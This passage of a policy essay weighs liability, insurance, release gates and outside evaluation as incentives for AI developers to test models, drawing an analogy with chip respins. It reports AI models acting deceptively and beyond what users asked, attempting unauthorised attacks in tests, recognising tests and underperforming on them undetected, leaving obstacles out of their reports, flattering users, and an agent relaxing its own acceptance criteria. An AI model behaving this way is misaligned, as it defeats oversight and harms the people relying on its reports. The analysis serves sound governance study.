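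A lack of assets is harder to overcome. A firm worth $32 million can lose only $32 million, whatever a court awards, so it would spend $11.6 million and accept a 31% chance of an escape. Punitive damages do not change that. Weil's framework therefore includes compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

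*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability deals directly with the core problem, which is that developers put others at risk. Other researchers give tort law a smaller role, filling gaps until regulators act. Liability has the advantage that no official has to know in advance which tests work. But it can only be the centrepiece if damages are large and reasonably predictable, and so far they are neither. And if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself, there will have been no earlier case in which a court could make the developer pay for the risk.

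### How insurance could put a price on testing

Insurance can make a developer pay this year for an accident that might happen in five years. Suppose an untested model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million claim, and a well-tested one has a 0.5% chance. Before adding its own costs and profit, an insurer would charge $10 million a year for the first and $2.5 million for the second. Testing would save the developer $7.5 million a year in premiums, whether or not an accident ever happened.

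Insurance rewards careful checking only if the insurer can tell a well-checked model from a poorly checked one. If it can't, it will charge both developers the same premium. Insurance then makes things worse, because an insured developer has less reason to check its model than an uninsured one. Insurers limit this by auditing customers and making them pay the first part of any loss.

AI is also difficult to insure because one fault can affect many customers at once, as happened in a milder form with CrowdStrike's outage. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten of them, totaling $100 million, and the total will rarely exceed $200 million. If the companies all use the same model and it fails for all of them together, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer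 now has a 1% chance of losing $10 billion.

Many insurers have responded by withdrawing. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the risk with the company that bought the policy, which may then choose AI products more carefully, but it gives the developer no insurance premium that rewards testing.

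The newspaper had also reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be small compared with the possible claims. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay for settlements. A developer that insures itself this way has a strong incentive to reduce its losses, but no outside insurer inspects its tests before taking on the risk.

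Some newer insurers link cover to testing. Armilla, which began selling policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025, assesses a model's performance first and pays out if it later falls well below the assessed level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Both mainly serve businesses that sell or use AI tools. Their policies could improve the testing of a customer-service agent, but they don't set a price on the chance that a leading developer's model escapes from its test environment.

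*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure developers against the largest risks and charge each according to the danger it creates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that no commercial insurer can cover human extinction, but expects measures against smaller catastrophes to reduce that risk too, to the extent that they share causes. A government insurer could cover losses too large for commercial insurers, but it would still have to judge how dangerous each model is from the same evidence that METR found inadequate, and politicians might press it to keep premiums low.

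The table compares these instruments with a respin on the features that make a respin a useful incentive.

| Instrument | Certain? | Prompt? | Does the firm that decides bear it? | Felt before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip respin | yes, for a serious fault found in first silicon | months | yes | yes |
| Negligence | no, the victim must prove carelessness and cause | years | as far as it can pay | only as a threat |
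| Strict liability | more so, but the victim must prove cause | years | as far as it can pay | only as a threat |
| Weil's punitive damages | no, courts would have to accept a new doctrine | years | as far as it can pay | after an accident, before a catastrophe |
| EU directive | fairly, but only for some harm to individuals | years | yes, despite any contract | only as a threat |
| California's suit | no, it depends on how the court counts | years | yes | no, though an order could prevent later harm |
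| Compulsory insurance priced on tests | yes | at each renewal | yes | yes |

Compulsory insurance comes closest to making failures costly to developers, since even a start-up with no assets would have to pay the premium before it released anything. But the premium covers only claims the law recognises, and a developer that courts will never hold responsible has nothing to insure. If no insurer would cover a model, compulsory insurance would in effect ban its release.

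## Could a required test before release do what mask costs do for chips?

A law could also forbid release until a model passes a test. Chip companies already face a similar moment at tapeout, when the team has to say that the design is ready because any later change may need new masks. The factory checks the layout and can refuse shapes that it can't print reliably. But the chip company has to judge for itself whether the logic is right, because the factory doesn't check that and will manufacture a processor that divides wrongly.

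AI development has no natural equivalent to mask costs. Weights change throughout training, staff may use unfinished versions for weeks, and a developer can release a model to a few customers on Monday and alter it on Friday. So someone has to create a release gate, a test or approval that a model must pass before people may use or buy it. So far, AI companies have mostly set their own gates.

### How much a gate could do

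The small model of checking gives a rough estimate of the effect. In it, the maker of a cheaply patched product did no checking because an escaped fault cost it only $2 million. Suppose an outside test catches half of the faults the maker misses, and failing the test delays the release by three months at a cost of $150 million. A fault the maker misses then costs it $76 million on average, and its best spending on checking rises from zero to $20.3 million. The chance that a fault remains in the released product falls from 100% to 6.6%.

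Most of that improvement comes from the maker's own checks, which now let through only 13% of faults. A weak test helps much less. If it catches one fault in ten, the maker spends $5.2 million and the chance of an escape is still 54%.

As with a respin, the delay encourages checking only if careful developers can avoid it. A fixed three-month wait for every model would not encourage checking.

### How OpenAI cleared GPT-6 Astra

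Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI first rates a model's dangerous capabilities. If they reach a level called High, OpenAI may not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. If they reach Critical, the safeguards must also cover development. A model rated Critical can therefore still be deployed if its safeguards are sufficient. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, and the company's top management makes the final decision.

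GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get a Critical rating, for its ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had judged on 7 August 2026 that the model might be that capable. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first judgement.

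The evidence covered misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider can't tell from the word "sufficiently" whether letting 8.5% through is low enough. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

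To pass, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it now monitors all of the model's work with tools for outside customers, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may also stop customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

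The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed, and on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company's head of safety systems said that the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what people had asked without checking back.

This is the best evidence that a company's own required test can stop the release of a finished product. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next version, appeared only 50 days after the cancellation. A chip company may wait longer than that just for the factory to make the revised chip.

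### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can remove a release requirement that it set for itself. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level. For a developer racing competitors, a pause could have cost far more than a respin.

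On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on published risk reports and outside review. METR examined the company's evidence on misalignment under this process. The policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic issued three more versions by 26 May.

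Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic's argument about competition has some force, because a developer that pauses alone loses sales while the public still gets a rival's model. Nobody has yet tested whether a leading developer would pause alone for six months, but shorter pauses are evidently possible. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue.

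Chip engineers face a smaller version of this problem when they let AI agents change their designs. An agent told to make a circuit meet a timing target could relax the target instead of improving the circuit. Wang proposes that the agent should not be able to change the acceptance criteria, and that any change to them should create a new version that someone else must approve. An AI developer could adopt the same rule by fixing its pass marks before it sees a model's results and giving an outside body a veto over later changes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given an outsider such a veto.

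### What the law requires in December 2026

Three laws now turn parts of these voluntary policies into duties, although New York's doesn't take effect until January.

| Law | Main duties for developers of the most advanced models | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | test models, reduce serious risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
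| California's SB 53 | publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents | since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

None of them makes a developer wait for an official to approve a general-purpose model. The EU's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The European Commission can demand information and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it would normally do so after release. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does require an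 assessment before sale for AI systems with certain high-risk uses, such as some medical devices, but a chatbot isn't in that category merely because it is very capable.

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It makes a company's own release checks legally binding, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its published framework. But the developer writes that framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause with only this rule in force, it would have had to explain the change but would not have been fined.

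New York came closer to setting a real condition for release. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

The fines differ greatly in size. In the small model, a guaranteed fine of $1 million would raise the cost of an escaped fault from $2 million to $3 million, and the developer would still do best to spend nothing on checks. A developer with $30 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $900 million under the EU Act, and even a 10% chance of that fine would justify spending $22.2 million on checks. However, these laws punish a developer for neglecting its duties, not for missing a fault. A company that runs ordinary tests, documents them well and overlooks something dangerous may owe nothing,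 so the laws encourage testing more than finding faults.

### Licences and approval before release

A licence would give the decision to a public body. Sam Altman suggested licensing the most capable models when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a government testing programme before deploying them. The penalty for not complying would be at least $1 million a day. A large developer might prefer to pay that minimum, since a model with sales of $10 billion a year and a 60% gross margin makes about $16 million a day in gross profit.

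Support for compulsory gates has also come from inside the industry. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to make the leading developers' safety frameworks mandatory and have auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforce them. Pachocki also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share a safety standard.

Without such a standard, a licensing body has to decide who has the burden of proof. If the developer must prove that a model won't try to escape human control, the licence becomes a ban, because no current test is good enough. Nearly every model will pass if the regulator must instead prove that it is dangerous. Regulators could avoid part of this problem by starting with requirements they can check today. An inspector can find out whether a test environment has a route to the internet, whether outsiders could steal the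 weights, and whether the developer can return users to the previous version within a day.

Members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. That would preserve their ability to repair models cheaply instead of requiring more checks before release. The requirement couldn't work for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so applying it strictly to them would amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

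A licence that applies only to sales would come too late to prevent harm done during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A developer waiting for a licence could still run thousands of agents internally. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use it, which is a more useful time to check. A government rule of this kind would need inspectors inside the company, because outsiders usually can't tell when a developer has started to use a new model.

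### Staged release

Staged release limits how many people an early fault can harm, and it also divides one big decision into several smaller ones. Repairs stay cheap throughout because the developer still controls every copy.

OpenAI released Astra in two such sequences. *GPT-6 Astra* announced that a limited set of organisations would get the model on 3 September and that paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers would follow over the coming days. The company released the most dangerous abilities more slowly. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work first, then members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. On 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model and wider access for trusted defenders.

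The two sequences protect against different things. A general rollout over a few days can expose an obvious fault. Suppose 1,000 people each use a model ten times a day for three days, which makes 30,000 sessions. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but one that occurs once in a million has only a 3% chance. Restricting the cybersecurity features to selected users can prevent misuse even if nobody learns anything new during the nine weeks.

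A staged release works as a check only if somebody can stop the next stage. If the release dates are already public and customers are waiting, the developer may treat each expansion as automatic. GPT-4o's sycophantic update passed a small user trial because the users liked it. A developer could avoid repeating that mistake by deciding before the first stage which results would halt the release, and by counting faults that users enjoy among them.

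### Could outside evaluators become like chip-tool vendors?

One proposal would have METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grow into an industry like the one that sells verification tools to chip makers. Vendors in that industry, such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, spread common methods as they compete.

Chip vendors sell several things that AI evaluators mostly can't offer yet. A customer can run a simulator on a secret design thousands of times a night without showing the design to the vendor. A formal tool either proves a property or produces an example that breaks it. Vendors can also sell ready-made tests for standard connections such as USB, because engineers have agreed on how those connections must behave. An AI evaluator usually provides a few weeks of expert work on one version of a model and then a judgement that other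 experts may dispute.

Evaluators have begun to build reusable tools. AISI tested Astra with Petri, software that uses language models to simulate a whole cybersecurity exercise, so that the model under test can't attack anything real. A developer could run a tool like that on every new version, but there would still be no agreed pass mark, and better software alone won't create one.

Who pays for the checking matters less for chips than it might for AI. A chip company pays the tool vendor and can ignore what the tool reports, but it rarely wants to, because an ignored fault may force a respin. A vendor whose tools missed faults would therefore lose customers. An AI developer that bears little of the external harm has a weaker reason to want faults found. If it could choose and pay its evaluator, it might prefer a lenient one, and evaluators would then compete to find fewer problems.

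Today's best-known evaluators avoid some of that pressure. The British government funds AISI, and Anthropic did not pay METR for its work on Mythos 5.1. But they depend on developers for access, and they can't stop a release. AISI tested Astra before the launch, with the model's cybersecurity filters switched off. It found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two of its predecessors (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026), and published this 25 days after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on AISI's and Apollo's evaluations, but OpenAI decided how much weight to give them.

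A California bill from 2025, SB 813, would have given outside evaluations more force by having the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and giving certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would make a certificate valuable, but it would also lead developers to look for the organisation that grants one most easily. A public body could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a fee on the whole industry. Developers would then fund the work but couldn't dismiss the people doing it.

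### Passing the test without being safe

A required test before release gives developers a reason to pass the test, which may not be the same as making the model safe. Chip companies are partly protected from this problem because a flawed design that did well in a badly planned simulation will still fail when engineers run the first manufactured chips. AI developers have no such independent check for rare or deliberate misbehaviour until the model is in use.

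Models can also recognise tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and expects tests to become more misleading over time. OpenAI found that when it instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on an evaluation, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. The model was following instructions, so the result shows only that it has the ability, not that it would do so uninstructed. Even so, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is now weaker evidence that a model lacks them.

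Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten is unsafe, and that a test fails 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. About 1.2% of the models that pass are then unsafe. If half of the unsafe models that the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well during it, that share rises to 6%. Repeated attempts also let more unsafe models pass. An unsafe model with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five tries, if the changes between tries alter its answers without making it safer.

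Testers can partly address this by keeping some tests secret, changing them often and counting earlier failures against a model. Using different testers also helps. OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face attack found no attempts by Astra to attack other systems, while AISI's simulations found many kinds of attempts. Both results can be accurate because the tests used different settings, but a required test that relied only on OpenAI's would have given a much more reassuring result. Monitoring after release can catch some of what both tests miss.

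### Re-checking after an update

A test required before release also misses whatever changes afterwards. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI published safety reports for Astra, for an update to two smaller models (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)), for GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)), for GPT-6 Cyber and for GPT-6.2. On average, the reports came about 19 days apart. The ten business days that METR had for Mythos 5.1 would take up most of that interval.

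How much testing each update needs depends on how much earlier evidence it invalidates. Wang calls this "revalidation locality" and measures it for chips as a fraction, Λ. If all the checks on a design together cost V, and the checks that a change makes out of date cost a part of that, Λ is the part divided by V. The cost of re-checking is then

O + Λ × V

where O is the cost of keeping track of which evidence still applies. In Wang's hypothetical example, V is 70 units of time, Λ is 0.25 and O is 4, so re-checking takes 21.5 units instead of 70. Reusing evidence saves time only if O is less than (1 − Λ) × V. The number of lines that an engineer edits is a poor guide to Λ, because one line can alter the timing of a whole chip.

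The same idea can be applied to the ways of repairing an AI model:

| Change | Earlier evidence that could still hold |
|---|---|
| Rollback | nearly all evidence about the old version, if its tools and filters are the same too |
| New filter | tests of the model without filters |
| New system prompt | tests of what the model can do without the prompt |
| More post-training | none with certainty |
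| New pretrained model | none |

Chip engineers can sometimes show that a change in one block cannot affect another. Nobody has a map of a model's weights that would show this, so after post-training the cautious value of Λ is 1. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 release supports this caution. Its two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. They also became easier to trick, and OpenAI had to adjust them. A developer that relied on Astra's results would have missed both changes.

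Repeating every test for each update would be expensive but possible. If a full evaluation costs $10 million, a developer that updates its model twelve times a year would spend $120 million, the price of three 3 nm mask sets. Automation makes much of the testing cheaper, and OpenAI already reruns old attempts to trick its models on each new one. Testing by experts is harder to repeat. A law could require it at fixed intervals and after any large change, while letting developers make urgent repairs first and test them afterwards. SB 53 already requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, so which updates need one depends on how regulators interpret those words.

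### What delay costs

A required test that delays a useful model harms the people who would have used it. Pachocki's strongest argument for training more capable models quickly is that defenders need them against attacks by other AI systems. If Astra can find flaws in widely used software, each month without it leaves some of those flaws open. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow defensive security work.

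Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what it prevents. Suppose a month's delay costs the developer and the public $500 million together, and further tests would lower the chance of a $50 billion disaster by two percentage points. The tests would save $1 billion on average, so they would justify a delay of up to two months. If they lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, they would justify about three days. A regulator who can't estimate these numbers even roughly will sometimes hold back a safe model for months. Giving defenders early access, as OpenAI tried to do with Daybreak Blue, lowers the cost of waiting.

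A required test before release removes part of the competitive disadvantage that led Anthropic to drop its promise, because rivals selling in the same market have to wait too. The EU Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. But no single government can delay training in another country or recall weights published there. A strict test in one market could therefore make local developers fall behind while people in that market download an untested model from elsewhere.
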